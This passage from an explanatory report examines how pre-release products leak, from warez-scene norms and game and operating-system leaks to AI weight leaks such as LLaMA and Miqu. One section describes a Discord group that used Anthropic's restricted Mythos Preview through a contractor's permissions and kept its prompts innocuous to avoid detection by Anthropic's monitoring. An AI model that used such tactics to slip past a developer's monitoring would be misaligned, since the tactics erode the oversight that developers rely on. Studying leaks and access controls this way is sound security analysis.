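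The rule probably also became harder to satisfy as the archive filled with the common builds. Newcomers had to look for rarer or very recent builds, and companies are more likely to still want recent builds kept private. Nobody seems to have measured how much of the collection the rule brought in.

Newcomers to the warez scene face similar pressure. TorrentFreak's *Pirates*, a 2019 interview, describes a man who spent months waiting in chat channels before other members began to trust him. Once he had access to one of the scene's private servers, he founded his own group and started making releases to get into more servers. The group made dozens in a few months. Eve describes the same loop more generally: members who supply material gain prestige, which gets them access to more servers, where they find more material.

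Groups in such a system have a reason to cheat, because they can gain status quickly by releasing untested copies or taking credit for another group's work. If many groups did this, the rankings would become meaningless and nobody would gain from competing.

To explain how the scene avoids this, Chandra applies the work of Elinor Ostrom, an economist who studied how communities manage forests and fisheries without private owners or outside regulation. Ostrom used the term "common-pool resource" for something that is difficult to keep people out of and that one person's use can make worse for others. In the warez scene, according to Chandra, that resource is the competition itself. Ostrom identified eight features of communities that manage such resources successfully over a long time. Chandra judged that the scene had seven of them and did not look for the eighth, which applies only to large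 systems with several layers. For instance, the scene has clear boundaries, and its members can change the rules, watch one another and impose penalties that range from insults to a permanent ban.

A dispute in 2007 shows how the penalties work. A group called TNT accused a rival, Unleashed, of stealing releases and of endangering everyone by recruiting in public forums, and published 178 files as evidence. Unleashed remained very active, but other groups left it out of the greetings they normally include in their release notes.

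The framework fits the warez scene well, but Chandra chose it in advance and sorted the text with its categories in mind. A stronger test would compare the scene with similar communities that collapsed, to see whether they lacked these features.

### Sharing or hoarding

The contribution rule encourages people to share what they find, but they also have reasons to hoard it. A rare build is worth more in a trade while few people have it, and sharing it more widely makes it more likely that somebody will tell outsiders.

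Warez groups release to the whole scene, because an unseen release earns no reputation, but many do not want their work to travel further. RiTUEL asked people not to list its releases on any public site and complained that others spread them. Eve also describes "internal" releases, which a group makes only for its own members. Some of the keenest *Survivor* fans similarly formed "brain trusts", small closed groups that published only their conclusions, and other fans resented the secrecy.

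Nobody knows how much collectors of test builds hoard, because a build that stays on a private hard drive leaves no public record. An archive with 40,000 releases shows that many people share their builds, but not how many others keep theirs private.

Motive matters because access that people keep to themselves spreads less but stays hidden longer. This is especially true of a hosted AI model. Someone who shares access to one may lose it, because each additional user might attract the company's attention, whereas sharing a copied file leaves the original copy in place.

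A simple calculation gives an idea of the difference. Suppose that each user has a 1% chance per day of giving the secret away, through a boast or a suspicious request, and that these chances are independent. The probability that *n* users stay hidden for *t* days is then

0.99^(n × t)

If each user has a 1% chance of revealing the secret on any given day, a group of five has about a 50% chance of keeping it for two weeks. For a group of 50, the chance is below one in a thousand. The 1% is invented, and real users influence one another, but the calculation shows why a group that wants to keep its access would stay small.

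It also explains a bias in the record. Companies and reporters find the groups that share widely, so known cases probably include too many careless groups and too few careful ones. A developer who hears of no outsiders using a restricted model may have kept them all out, or may have missed a few discreet ones.

### The group that used Mythos Preview

The Discord group that used Mythos Preview was fairly discreet, and the public did not hear about it for two weeks. Slashdot's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* quotes the Bloomberg report that revealed the group. According to Bloomberg's source, the members wanted to play around with new models and did not want to wreak havoc. They tried tasks like building simple websites and did not give the model any prompts related to cybersecurity.

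The source said the group showed this restraint because it hoped to avoid detection by Anthropic. The members may also not have wanted to hurt anyone. We can't tell from their behaviour, because intruders who cared only about avoiding detection would have acted the same way.

Almost everything known about these aims comes from one person. Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) cites documents its reporters viewed and a source who asked not to be named for fear of reprisal. The Next Web adds that Bloomberg received screenshots and a live demonstration. Anthropic said it was investigating the report and had no evidence that the access had affected its core systems or gone beyond an outside vendor's environment.

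The live demonstration is the strongest of this evidence because it is much harder to fake than a screenshot. It very likely means that somebody in the group could use the model when Bloomberg was watching. It is weaker evidence that the group got in on the day of the announcement, because that claim depends on the source's word and any dates in the documents. It also cannot show what the other members typed when they were alone. Anthropic's logs would be much better evidence of that than any interview.

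The source also had an interest in making the group look harmless. Bloomberg's description suggests that the source was the contractor whose permissions the group had used, and who therefore had the most to lose. The decision to talk is a little puzzling, because publicity was likely to end the access the members had carefully hidden. Perhaps the source wanted recognition after all, or to embarrass Anthropic about its security.

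### What the motives predict

If hunters gain respect by getting what others cannot, a restriction makes a model more attractive to them. A warning that the model is dangerous probably adds to this, since it implies that the model is powerful and that few people will be allowed to try it. Anthropic both restricted Mythos Preview and warned about its dangers. According to Fortune, Sam Altman of OpenAI called Anthropic's promotion of the model "fear-based marketing". Marketing that impresses customers will also impress people who collect unreleased models, whether or not Anthropic intended the warning as marketing.

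But the effect of the warning is hard to isolate. Hunters follow every major developer, and Mythos was already famous from the draft that leaked in March. According to Bloomberg's source, the Discord group also had access to other unreleased Anthropic models, which suggests that its members would have tried Mythos Preview even if Anthropic had described it as safe. The warez evidence has a similar problem, because publishers have good reason to put their newest protection on the games they expect to be most popular.

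How outsiders behave once they have access depends on the group. File-sharing communities can restrain themselves, and some have voluntarily adopted copyright rules, which Bodó (2013) examined in *Set the fox to watch the geese*. In the warez scene, groups enforce their rules by withholding respect. This works on people who want the respect, but it has little effect on a reseller who wants money and none on a criminal or spy who never joined the community. A group's good intentions also offer no protection once a member passes the access on to someone else.

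Fear of being caught can restrain people even when their group does not. If Bloomberg's source was right about why the members avoided cybersecurity prompts, Anthropic's monitoring influenced their behavior even while it failed to detect them. That influence depended on their believing they might be watched.

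## How early did software, games and media leak before AI?

Outsiders have obtained unfinished games years before release and finished ones about a week and a half before. The table below lists well-documented cases from games, phones and operating systems, including two secrets that lasted until the maker revealed them.

| Product | What got out | Date of the leak | Official date | Lead time | Route |
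|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-Life 2, existence of the game | Only rumours | None | Unveiled at the E3 trade fair, 2003 | None | None |
| Half-Life 2, code and playable version | A copy, unfinished | 2 and 7 October 2003 | Released November 2004 | About 13 months | Break-in |
| iOS 11, final build | A copy | 8 September 2017 | Apple's event, 12 September 2017 | 4 days | Anonymous source, probably an employee |
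| Windows 11, a build number | Knowledge | 1 June 2021 | Unveiled 24 June 2021 | 23 days | An employee's public post |
| Windows 11, build 21996 | A copy | 15 June 2021 | Unveiled 24 June 2021 | 9 days | Unclear |
| Grand Theft Auto VI, early footage | Knowledge | 17–18 September 2022 | Released 19 November 2026 | 4 years and 2 months | Break-in |
| The Legend of Zelda: Tears of the Kingdom | A copy, finished | By 1 May 2023 | Released 12 May 2023 | 11 days | Copies sold early |
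| Grand Theft Auto VI, later gameplay | Knowledge, from a copy the leaker held | By 18 August 2026 | Released 19 November 2026 | 3 months | Unclear |
| Grand Theft Auto VI, names of the cast | Nothing confirmed | None | Released 19 November 2026 | None | None |

The copies of iOS 11, Windows 11 and Zelda leaked four to eleven days before the planned announcement or release. Shortly before a launch, a company has to put copies on servers or in shops, where many more people can reach them. The break-ins happened much earlier, because an intruder can break in at any stage of development.

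Lead times also depend on the maker's schedule. Valve had promised Half-Life 2 for September 2003. If it had kept to that date, the stolen code would have leaked after the game's release. Lead times also vary with whether they are measured to the announcement or the release. Build 21996 of Windows 11 leaked nine days before Microsoft presented the system, but 16 weeks before its general release on 5 October 2021.

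### The last days before launch

Apple had put the final build of iOS 11, its phone operating system, on its own servers several days before the event where it planned to present its new phones. As with Microsoft's update service in 2015, anyone who knew the addresses could download the files, but Apple's addresses were too long to guess. The BBC confirmed that an anonymous source had sent them to two Apple news sites, in a report quoted by Daring Fireball's *BBC Confirms iOS 11 GM URLs Were Leaked to 9to5Mac and MacRumors* (2017). John Gruber, who writes Daring Fireball, was nearly certain that the source was an Apple employee acting out of malice, but the BBC did not confirm where the source worked.

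The sites got the software late on a Friday. *iOS Leak* (Morris, 2017) reports that by Sunday the developer Steven Troughton-Smith had found three unreleased iPhones in it. The build also seemed to confirm a face-recognition system, a watch with its own mobile connection and a sharper Apple TV, according to iPhone in Canada's *Apple Employee Leaked iOS 11 GM Download Links to MacRumors, 9to5Mac*. People had already extracted some of these details the month before from leaked software for Apple's HomePod speaker. But now one copied file had revealed a whole range of products, and nobody had needed to see a phone. The iPhone 4, by contrast, leaked after an Apple employee lost one in a bar and a stranger sold it to the news site Gizmodo.

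It's less clear how Windows 11 got out. On 1 June 2021 a Microsoft employee mentioned build 21996 in a public post on GitHub, a site where programmers share and discuss code, according to BetaWiki's *Windows 11 build 21996*. A build number reveals little, but collectors then know what to look for. Two weeks later, screenshots of the build appeared on Chinese social media, and complete copies were on download sites and file-sharing networks shortly afterwards, according to bit-tech's *Windows 11 Pro leaks, Build 21996.1 ISO being shared online* (2021). Windows Central's *Windows 11 with new UX confirmed in a leak* confirmed that the build was real and said much of its design was familiar from Windows 10X, a system Microsoft had abandoned. Microsoft lost the surprise it had planned for 24 June, but it still decided when to release the finished product.

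Nintendo planned to release The Legend of Zelda: Tears of the Kingdom for its Switch console on 12 May 2023. Over the last weekend of April, physical copies of the finished game turned up for sale, for $300 according to Stuff (2023). The listings soon disappeared, but by Monday the whole game was online as a file that anyone could copy. The fan site Zelda Dungeon checked the material and found it authentic, according to Lloyd (2023) in *Warning*. Stuff assumed that one of the early buyers had made the copy, which fits the timing, but said it did not know how the game had got out.

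People soon posted pictures of the game running without a Switch, on ordinary computers using an emulator, a program that imitates a console. According to PC Gamer's *Zelda*, it ran at 20 to 30 frames per second, which is playable but not smooth. The teams behind the two main Switch emulators, Yuzu and Ryujinx, banned all discussion of the leaked game from their chat servers. PC Gamer later reported that their users then had to sort through a mixture of piracy and malware.

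Nintendo could take down anything that relied on a company willing to act on copyright complaints. It acted against people streaming the game on video platforms, and one of the largest Discord servers showing it shut down. Some streamers moved to smaller platforms. Nintendo could not recall the file itself, because each person who downloaded it had a complete game that worked without Nintendo's servers.

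In February 2024 Nintendo sued Tropic Haze, the maker of Yuzu, and claimed that people had pirated the game more than a million times in the week and a half before release, or around 90,000 times a day, according to Video Games Chronicle's *Nintendo says latest Zelda was pirated 1 million times pre-release*. Nintendo was seeking damages, so it had an interest in a high figure, and a count of downloads includes people who downloaded twice or would never have bought the game. Even a tenth of that figure would mean that 100,000 people got the game early because a few cartridges went on sale too soon.

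Film studios face the same problem with discs, like those the Sparks Group allegedly got from wholesalers. A company that sells a physical product has to trust everyone who handles it on the way to the customer, and can't easily tell afterwards which of them leaked a copy.

### Break-ins during development

Rockstar Games' Grand Theft Auto VI leaked much earlier, while the game was still in development. Over a weekend in September 2022, a hacker published more than 90 screenshots and videos of the game, then the most eagerly awaited in the industry. *Leak of ‘Grand Theft Auto VI’ hits the internet* (Schreier and D'Anastasio, 2022) reported that the footage was authentic and described leaks of this kind as rare. TechPowerUp pointed out that the graphics looked plain because Rockstar was still designing how the game would play.

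The hacker was Arion Kurtaj, a British 17-year-old who was on bail for earlier offences. He was staying in a hotel for protection from rival hackers, and the police had confiscated his computer, according to Martin (2026), in *‘Grand Theft Auto VI’ hacker sentenced to seven years*. He broke into Rockstar anyway, using an Amazon Fire Stick plugged into the hotel television. In the same month he broke into the taxi company Uber and the financial company Revolut. Kurtaj had talent but hardly any equipment, which suggests that an attacker can reach a company's internal files without much funding.

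A court heard that Kurtaj also threatened to publish the game's source code, according to The Independent's *Teen who leaked Grand Theft Auto 6 footage blackmailed developer Rockstar*. That would have been much worse than leaking the videos, which go out of date as the developers improve the game. Someone with the code could study how the game works and look for ways to cheat in it or attack its players.

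YouTube removed the videos from major channels at Rockstar's request, but thousands of smaller accounts had already reposted them. Rockstar said it did not expect the intrusion to affect its online services or to have any medium- or long-term effect on its games in development. According to GamesRadar's *The GTA 6 leak cost Rockstar $5 million* (2023), Rockstar later told a court that the recovery had cost $5 million and taken "thousands of hours" of staff time.

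Rockstar estimated that, despite the leak, Grand Theft Auto VI took $3.79 billion in shops and online on its first day, 19 November 2026 (Chapman and Landrum, 2026, *‘Grand Theft Auto VI’ sets record with $3.79B in first-day retail sales*). The research firm Sensor Tower put the figure at $2.36 billion. The $5 million was about 0.2% of even the lower estimate. We can't tell whether the game would have sold more without the leak, but any loss was too small to stop the launch from setting a record.

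By then Rockstar had suffered another leak. In August 2026 an anonymous hacker called LEEK began posting new clips of the game. Some people suspected that the clips were altered footage of the previous game in the series. LEEK responded with a clip in which a character shot the letters "LEEK" into a wall, and Push Square concluded in *GTA 6 Gameplay Leaker Has an Actual Build of the Game* (2026) that the hacker had a working version. The clip is good evidence because footage that Rockstar had recorded for its own use could not have included the name. A skilled programmer might still have staged the scene in a modified older game, and Rockstar had not confirmed the clips when Scribner (2026) wrote about them in *The "Grand Theft Auto VI" leak is speeding ahead*.

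LEEK claimed to be protesting because Rockstar was taking orders for downloads but offered no physical edition. The hacker also invited fans to vote on the next leak by buying a cryptocurrency, so money may have been a motive. Most of the clips came down after copyright claims, but accounts that shared them still collected millions of views. Rockstar's parent company, Take-Two, lost about $2 billion in market value and regained it within days. The drop is weak evidence of harm because it was so brief and share prices move for many reasons.

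A leak of one kind of material doesn't mean that everything has leaked. Rockstar kept some secrets despite two intrusions. Both hackers mostly showed how the game looked and played. According to Chapman and Landrum, the names of the cast stayed unconfirmed until release, although dozens of actors, agents and technicians must have known some of them.

Valve's experience with Half-Life 2 was more damaging. The game was only a rumour until Valve's surprise announcement at the E3 trade fair in 2003, according to Kotaku. The announcement gave fans a reason to go looking for more, and a few months later Axel Gembe, a German fan of the first Half-Life, broke into Valve's network. Kotaku Australia reports that he wanted to discover something about the sequel that nobody else knew and gain standing among other fans by sharing it.

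Someone began reading the email of Valve's co-founder, Gabe Newell, on or around 11 September, according to a later post by Newell quoted by Pinsent Masons. Newell's computer started behaving strangely soon afterwards. The source code for Half-Life 2 appeared online on 2 October and an unfinished version of the game on 7 October, according to the fan wiki Combine OverWiki. The intruder, Gembe, had been inside Valve for about three weeks before the public knew. If he had kept the code to himself, the public might never have found out, and Half-Life 2 would be counted as a game that did not leak.

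Gembe denies uploading the code, and Combine OverWiki attributes the upload to a friend. If that is right, Gembe lost control of the files much as Valve had. The stolen copy was incomplete, with only the main line of the code's development, and Gembe had to change the code before the game would run. But it also included enough artwork and other files for people to build a working version and play parts of the game a year before Valve finished it.

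Valve had already missed its September release date when the code came out, so the leak explains at most part of that year of delay. It probably added some time, since a company has to find out what an intruder touched. Valve had not told the public how far behind it was, and the leak let outsiders see how much work remained. That may have embarrassed Valve more than the theft did.

### What is a delay worth in sales?

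These cases show how early a product can escape, but not how much a maker gains by holding it back a little longer. The best figures on that come from Denuvo, a copy-protection system that publishers build into PC games to stop people from playing copies they have not bought. Pirates try to crack it. Unlike the leaks above, this contest starts on the day of release, when customers get locked copies. The publisher wants the lock to last through the weeks in which most people buy.

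William Volckmann, an economist at the University of North Carolina, studied 86 games protected by Denuvo that came out on the online shop Steam between September 2014 and the end of 2022. Heise's *Games* reports that he found no characteristic that explained why pirates cracked some games sooner than others. They did not crack expensive or well-reviewed games any faster. The timing of a crack is therefore close to random, which is useful to economists but means publishers can't predict how long their protection will last.

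Volckmann could therefore compare games of the same age, some cracked and some not. If the cracked games sold less from then on, piracy was the likely reason. Steam doesn't publish sales figures, so Volckmann estimated them from user review and player counts, according to Slashdot's *The True Cost of Game Piracy*.

A game that pirates cracked in its first week earned about 20% less in total than it would have earned with its protection intact. For a crack after six weeks the loss was 5%, and after 12 weeks it was close to zero, as WN Hub's *Study* (2024) summarised the results. A simple curve passes close to all three figures:

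loss = 20% × 2^(−*w*/3)

Here *w* is how many weeks the protection lasts, and the loss halves every three weeks. The curve gives 5% at six weeks and 1.25% at 12. The curve is only a convenient way to read three published numbers, but it shows how much the first weeks matter. A publisher whose protection lasts six weeks avoids three quarters of the potential loss, and another six weeks would avoid most of the rest.

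A later crack causes a smaller loss because it can only reduce the sales a publisher has yet to make. Volckmann concluded that publishers have little reason to keep Denuvo for more than three months, particularly because many players dislike it and it can cause technical problems. According to TechSpot, several big publishers already remove it some months after launch.

TechSpot also reports that Denuvo protected around 15% of revenue on average over the whole sample. The most it could protect was 20%, and a game would save 15% if its protection lasted about six weeks. Six weeks was not necessarily typical, because a mixture of games cracked immediately and games that stayed protected for months would produce the same average.

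The estimated 20% loss from piracy may be too low. The timing of cracks looked random only among games that interested pirates. If pirates ignored the dull ones, the uncracked games in the comparison were less popular to begin with, and their sales may have fallen faster for that reason. The comparison would then understate the sales lost to piracy. Reviews are also a rough measure of sales, though pirates normally can't leave them on Steam, so they at least track paying customers.

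Other figures are more doubtful. Irdeto, which sells the anti-piracy software Denuvo, counted illegal downloads of a big sports game that was released without such protection and that pirates cracked the same day. DSOGaming reports 355,664 downloads over two weeks and a potential loss of $21,336,283. That is $59.99 per download, so Irdeto must have assumed that everyone who downloaded the game illegally would otherwise have paid full price. Many of them would not have bought it, though some surely would have.

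Irdeto also stressed that 12% of the downloads happened on the first day, as a reason to protect a game at launch. An even spread over the two weeks would have put 7% on the first day, so demand was higher at the start, but 88% of the downloads still came later. Volckmann reached the same conclusion with much better evidence, a comparison of cracked and intact games.

### Why a list of famous leaks misleads

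Volckmann started with a list of protected games and checked what happened to each, so the data include games whose protection held. But most cases in the table at the start of this section were included because they leaked, so anyone who averaged them would conclude that secrets rarely last.

An invented example shows the size of the error. Suppose ten companies each give a new game to outside testers and release it 12 weeks later. Three of the games leak publicly, after one, three and five weeks. Another leaks after two weeks, but only to a few collectors who tell nobody. The other six stay private until release.

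The three public leaks happened after three weeks on average, but this understates how long secrets last because it leaves out most of the games, which never leaked. For each of those, we know only that the secret held for 12 weeks. If the company had waited longer to release the game, it might have leaked in week 13 or stayed secret for years. Statisticians call such observations censored, because we don't know whether or when the game would have leaked.

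A simple way to include the censored cases is to add up all the weeks in which a leak could have happened and divide by the number of leaks:

average time to a leak = total weeks at risk ÷ number of leaks

A game that leaks stops adding weeks when it leaks, and a game that holds adds all 12.

| What the count includes | Leaks | Weeks at risk | Average time to a leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the famous leaks | 3 | 9 | 3 weeks |
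| All ten games, with the hidden leak counted as a game that held | 3 | 93 | 31 weeks |
| All ten games, with the hidden leak counted correctly | 4 | 83 | About 21 weeks |

Leaving out the games that didn't leak makes secrets look about seven times as fragile as they are, while missing the hidden leak makes them look 50% more durable. The first error is much larger in this example only because the invented numbers include six games that didn't leak and one hidden leak. If half of the games with no known leak had really leaked to someone who kept quiet, the true average time before a leak would be much shorter.

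The formula also assumes that a leak is equally likely every week, which isn't true of real products. Zelda was presumably much safer in January 2023 than in the last days of April, when retailers already had boxed copies. An average over the whole period would have led Nintendo to overestimate the risk in January and underestimate it in late April.

Leak records also rarely include the date when an outsider could first have got hold of the product, so the lead times in the table don't show how long it took to leak. For a shop leak, that date is roughly when the boxes leave the factory, but for a break-in it could be any day since the company first connected its computers to the internet. Grand Theft Auto VI has the longest lead time in the table, but that is almost no evidence of how quickly a determined hacker could have reached it.

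Famous products are also overrepresented in the record. Millions of people wanted to see Grand Theft Auto VI, which gave hackers a reason to steal it and reporters a reason to write about the theft. A leak of new accounting software might reach a few dozen people and go unreported. Volckmann found no link between a game's popularity and how quickly its Denuvo protection was cracked, but the sample included only commercial games that pirates might want, so we can't infer from it how a product that nobody is hunting would fare.

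Finally, the record changes as old material comes to light. For some time, build 21996 was the earliest version of Windows 11 the public had seen. Then Winaero's *Internal pre-release Windows 11 builds from April-May 2021 leaked to the public* reported that several earlier internal builds had appeared online. The files carry the dates Microsoft made them, but not the date they left the company. The table is right if a collector got them much later, perhaps from a former employee, but if somebody had them before Microsoft announced the system and kept quiet, Windows 11 leaked weeks earlier than the table shows.

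## What happened to AI model weights that were restricted or withheld?

By December 2026, nobody had publicly confirmed a leak of closed model weights from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. The weights that leaked came from Meta, the French developer Mistral and NovelAI, a small company that sells AI writing and image tools. In at least two of the four best-known cases, the developer had already given copies to people outside the company, much as Nintendo had to send finished games to shops.

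### LLaMA, 2023

Meta announced LLaMA, a family of four language models with 7 to 65 billion parameters (the individual numbers that make up the weights), on 24 February 2023. According to Meta's *Introducing LLaMA* (2023), researchers in universities, government, civil society and industry could apply for access, which Meta would grant case by case. The licence allowed only noncommercial research. Meta gave successful applicants the weights themselves because it thought limited access was holding back work on problems like bias and false statements. It also promoted the smaller models as suitable for people without much computing power, which would include people who obtained a copy without permission.

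About a week later, a user called "llamanon" posted a torrent link to the weights on the message board 4chan, in a discussion where people tried out chatbots for role-playing. A torrent lets people download a file in pieces from one another, so no central server holds the only copy. The Verge's *Meta's powerful AI language model has leaked online* and CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online* date the post to Friday 3 March. Analytics India Magazine's *Meta's LLaMA Leaked to the Public, Thanks To 4chan* puts it on Thursday evening in India, which was still Thursday in the United States. The restriction therefore lasted six or seven days.

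Someone then proposed adding the torrent to Meta's own GitHub page, supposedly to "save bandwidth". The proposal included a link to Meta's application form, apparently to mock the form.

The leaked files were genuine. Matthew Di Ferrante, a machine learning engineer, told The Verge that he had compared them with the official model and that they matched. Meta would not discuss where the leak came from, but Joelle Pineau, who managed its AI research, acknowledged that some people had "tried to circumvent the approval process".

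Analytics India Magazine reported that the leaker's files still contained a unique identifier that Meta had added to trace leaks. If so, Meta could have identified whose copy had leaked, although that person might have passed it to someone else before it reached 4chan. Meta has not publicly confirmed the identifier or named a leaker. The magazine noticed no action against llamanon in the first few days, but a company could investigate or cut off a researcher privately.

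Meta tried to remove copies. On 6 March it asked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, to take down the weights, and the site complied. Vice's *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* quotes a notice that called one such copy an "unauthorized distribution of Meta Properties". Two weeks later Meta had GitHub remove a program that downloaded the weights from another server. These requests made the model harder to find, but they did not affect the torrent or people who already had the model.

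Hardware was a weaker barrier than some experts expected. Stella Biderman, who directed the research group EleutherAI, told The Verge that most people did not own the equipment to run the largest version at all. That was true of the model as Meta supplied it. But users could shrink it by storing each parameter less precisely, a technique called quantisation. The memory needed for the weights is roughly

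gigabytes = billions of parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

The smallest LLaMA needs 28 gigabytes of memory at 32 bits per parameter, more than almost any home graphics card had in 2023. Storing each parameter in 8 bits reduces that to 7 gigabytes and makes the model's answers slightly worse. The model needs some additional memory for its calculations, but a good gaming PC can run it.

Within days, users had the smallest model running on one consumer graphics card, and one researcher got several words a second from an ordinary desktop processor. On 10 March the programmer Georgi Gerganov released llama.cpp, free software for running the models on everyday computers. *Runaway LLaMA*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, reports that Simon Willison ran the 13-billion-parameter version on a MacBook. Another user fitted the 65-billion-parameter version onto a single data-centre chip. The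 article notes that much of this activity did not depend on the leak, since approved researchers could experiment in the same way.

### Meta's defence and the evidence of harm

Meta stood by its policy. A spokesperson told Vice that the release strategy allowed it to "balance responsibility and openness", and Fortune (2023) reported that Meta would continue its open research. On 18 July 2023, less than five months after the first announcement, Meta published the weights of Llama 2 under a licence that also allowed most commercial uses.

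Chris Meserole of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, thought the leak had left LLaMA "in the worst place of all". He told CyberScoop that it was still fairly closed to the general public but available to any malicious person who looked for it. The licence still bound law-abiding researchers and companies, while criminals could ignore it. This is a good objection to a restriction that has already failed, but a less persuasive one to restricting a model in the first place, because openly releasing LLaMA would have given criminals the same files a week earlier.

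Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, the heads of the US Senate Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, & the Law (2023), objected to Meta's original decision. In a letter to Mark Zuckerberg dated 6 June, they called the full model's appearance online regrettable but predictable. They accepted that open models could help researchers find weaknesses and keep a few companies from dominating AI, but they thought Meta had done little to assess the risks. They asked how many researchers had received the weights, how Meta had vetted those researchers, and whether it had considered alternatives such as hosted access.

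The senators also compared how LLaMA and ChatGPT handled a request for a note in which someone pretends to be a person's son and asks for money. ChatGPT refused, but LLaMA, a raw model that Meta had not trained to refuse such requests, wrote the note. The danger was that people could use AI to produce thousands of convincing notes cheaply, since anybody can write a single one without it.

The letter gave little evidence that this had happened. It mentioned people using LLaMA to write Tinder profiles and messages, and troubling answers from Alpaca, a Stanford chatbot based on the model. It acknowledged that the full scope of possible abuse "remains to be seen".

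The researchers who built Alpaca worked with Meta's licence in mind and withheld the model's weights while they discussed the matter with Meta. Users got a Discord chatbot based on LLaMA to produce hate speech, but its maker said he had downloaded LLaMA legitimately. These examples show what people could do with LLaMA, but they aren't evidence of what the leak added.

Days after the leak, the researchers Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan knew of no documented malicious use of any language model, according to The Verge. They excluded things like students cheating on essays. It was too early to tell what would happen later. A fraudster who ran LLaMA at home would have left no record with Meta, and the victim would have had no reason to suspect a particular model. From July, the fraudster could also have downloaded Llama 2 legally. Any harm caused by the leak is therefore very hard to separate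 from harm that would have happened anyway.

Biderman pointed to a different harm, that companies will trust researchers less and share less with them if researchers pass on what companies give them in good faith. Meta's release of Llama 2 suggests that this did not happen at Meta, though other companies may have concluded that they should keep their weights private.

### NovelAI, Miqu and Llama 3.1

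Intruders stole NovelAI's model weights. The company launched an anime-style image generator on 3 October 2022 and confirmed on 6 October that intruders had got into its code repositories. The next day, its models and source code were circulating on 4chan. NovelAI had never given the weights to outsiders, so no one who shared them was breaking an agreement with the company.

NovelAI had built its model by further training Stable Diffusion, an image model whose weights had been public since August. Hobbyists already had software for running Stable Diffusion on home computers, so they could use the NovelAI model almost immediately. Many then blended the stolen weights with other models and published the results, often without making clear where the component weights came from. NovelAI could keep selling its service and train better models, but it had no practical way to get the stolen model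 back.

In late January 2024, an anonymous user uploaded a model called Miqu to Hugging Face. People who tried it noticed that its answers resembled those of Mistral's closed models. On 31 January, Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early customer had leaked an old model. Mistral had trained the model from Llama 2 to start working with selected customers quickly. Mensch said the leaked copy carried a watermark, a hidden mark that can show where it came from.

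Mensch's explanation is strong evidence that the model was real, since a company gains little by falsely admitting to a leak. He said Mistral finished Miqu's main training on the day it released another model, Mistral 7B, in late September 2023, so Miqu stayed private among customers for at most four months. Mensch jokingly suggested that the uploader consider crediting Mistral, rather than demanding that Hugging Face delete the upload.

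The leak of Llama 3.1 405B was the least important of the four, though it involved by far the largest model. A torrent appeared on 4chan on 22 July 2024, and Meta published the weights the next day as planned. The files took up about 800 gigabytes, so many people would still have been downloading them when the official version came out. Meta does not seem to have confirmed the leak or explained its source, but anyone who had the leaked weights could then check them against the official ones.

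Like the early copies of Zelda, this model leaked shortly before its planned release. But Nintendo lost control of a game it wanted to sell, while Meta was about to give its model away and lost at most some publicity and a day to make final changes.

### GPT-2, the model that did not leak

OpenAI's largest GPT-2 model is the best-known case of a restriction on weights that held. When OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019, it published only the smallest of four versions because it feared that people would use the strongest for fake news, spam and impersonation. It released larger versions in May and August, and released the largest, with 1.5 billion parameters, on 5 November, after withholding it for 264 days.

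The largest model is not known to have leaked during this period. OpenAI had shared it with few outsiders. In August it named four research partners, including Cornell University and the University of Texas at Austin. The partners were studying misuse, bias and ways to detect machine-written text, and had signed agreements on how they could use the model.

Other people built their own versions in the meantime. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, announced in June 2019 that he had trained a copy of the largest model and would publish it. He changed his mind after discussing the risks with OpenAI and others. His copy also turned out to be weaker than the original, so publishing it might have had little effect.

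On 20 August OpenAI pointed out that nobody had yet publicly released a language model as large as the largest GPT-2. Two days later Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, who had recently finished master's degrees at Brown University, released OpenGPT-2, which had the same number of parameters and performed similarly on many standard tests. They estimated that training it would cost about $50,000 in rented computing, which they covered with free credits. In September the software company Salesforce released the weights of CTRL, a slightly larger model that it had designed independently.

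OpenAI planned its own public release, which came after 264 days, but a public substitute appeared after 189. Under Commey's condition for a head start, defenders therefore had at most 189 days to prepare. Keeping the original secure for the last 75 days gained them little. A capable adversary might have trained a substitute even sooner and kept it secret.

When OpenAI published the largest model, it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. This does not show whether withholding the model prevented any misuse, because the most dangerous version was unavailable for most of that time, and people who might have misused it may have found it not good enough to bother with.

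### Closed models since 2020

OpenAI announced GPT-3 in May 2020 and offered hosted access, but never published its weights. More than six years later, no public copy has been confirmed. The same is true of GPT-4, Anthropic's Claude models and Google's main Gemini models. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos*, used "leaked" to mean that outsiders had gained access to a hosted model, which did not give them its weights. Anthropic's accidental release of the Claude Code source in March 2026 exposed the program that connects to the model, but not the model's weights.

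OpenAI kept GPT-3's weights private, but GPT-3's abilities did not stay exclusive. Meta reported that the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA beat GPT-3 on most tests, although GPT-3 was about 13 times larger. When LLaMA leaked in March 2023, the public got a model comparable to GPT-3 less than three years after OpenAI announced GPT-3, without any failure of OpenAI's security. Test scores are an imperfect guide to usefulness, but for many purposes it no longer mattered much whether someone had GPT-3 or LLaMA.

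One alleged leak of closed weights remains unconfirmed. In *numbat*, an anonymous Hugging Face user, burner22, claimed to have published an unfinished version of Anthropic's next Mythos-class model. According to the description, the model has about 14 trillion parameters and totals 7.72 terabytes, and Anthropic's evaluation team had compressed it for testing.

The uploader's evidence is poor. The name "numbat" supposedly appeared in the leaked Claude Code source, but that source was public, so anyone could have borrowed the name. Most of the other arguments are about whether the files fit together and follow the right format, but a forger could generate files that do both and contain meaningless numbers. When asked whether the files were real, burner22 answered "Yes" but refused to explain where they came from.

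Di Ferrante could test the leaked LLaMA against an official copy, but no outsider has an official copy of an Anthropic model. The best alternative would be to run the complete model and see whether it performed as well as expected. The uploader estimates that this would take about 85 specialised chips, and it would also mean running code written by an anonymous stranger. Without such a test or a statement from Anthropic, the upload should not count as a leak.

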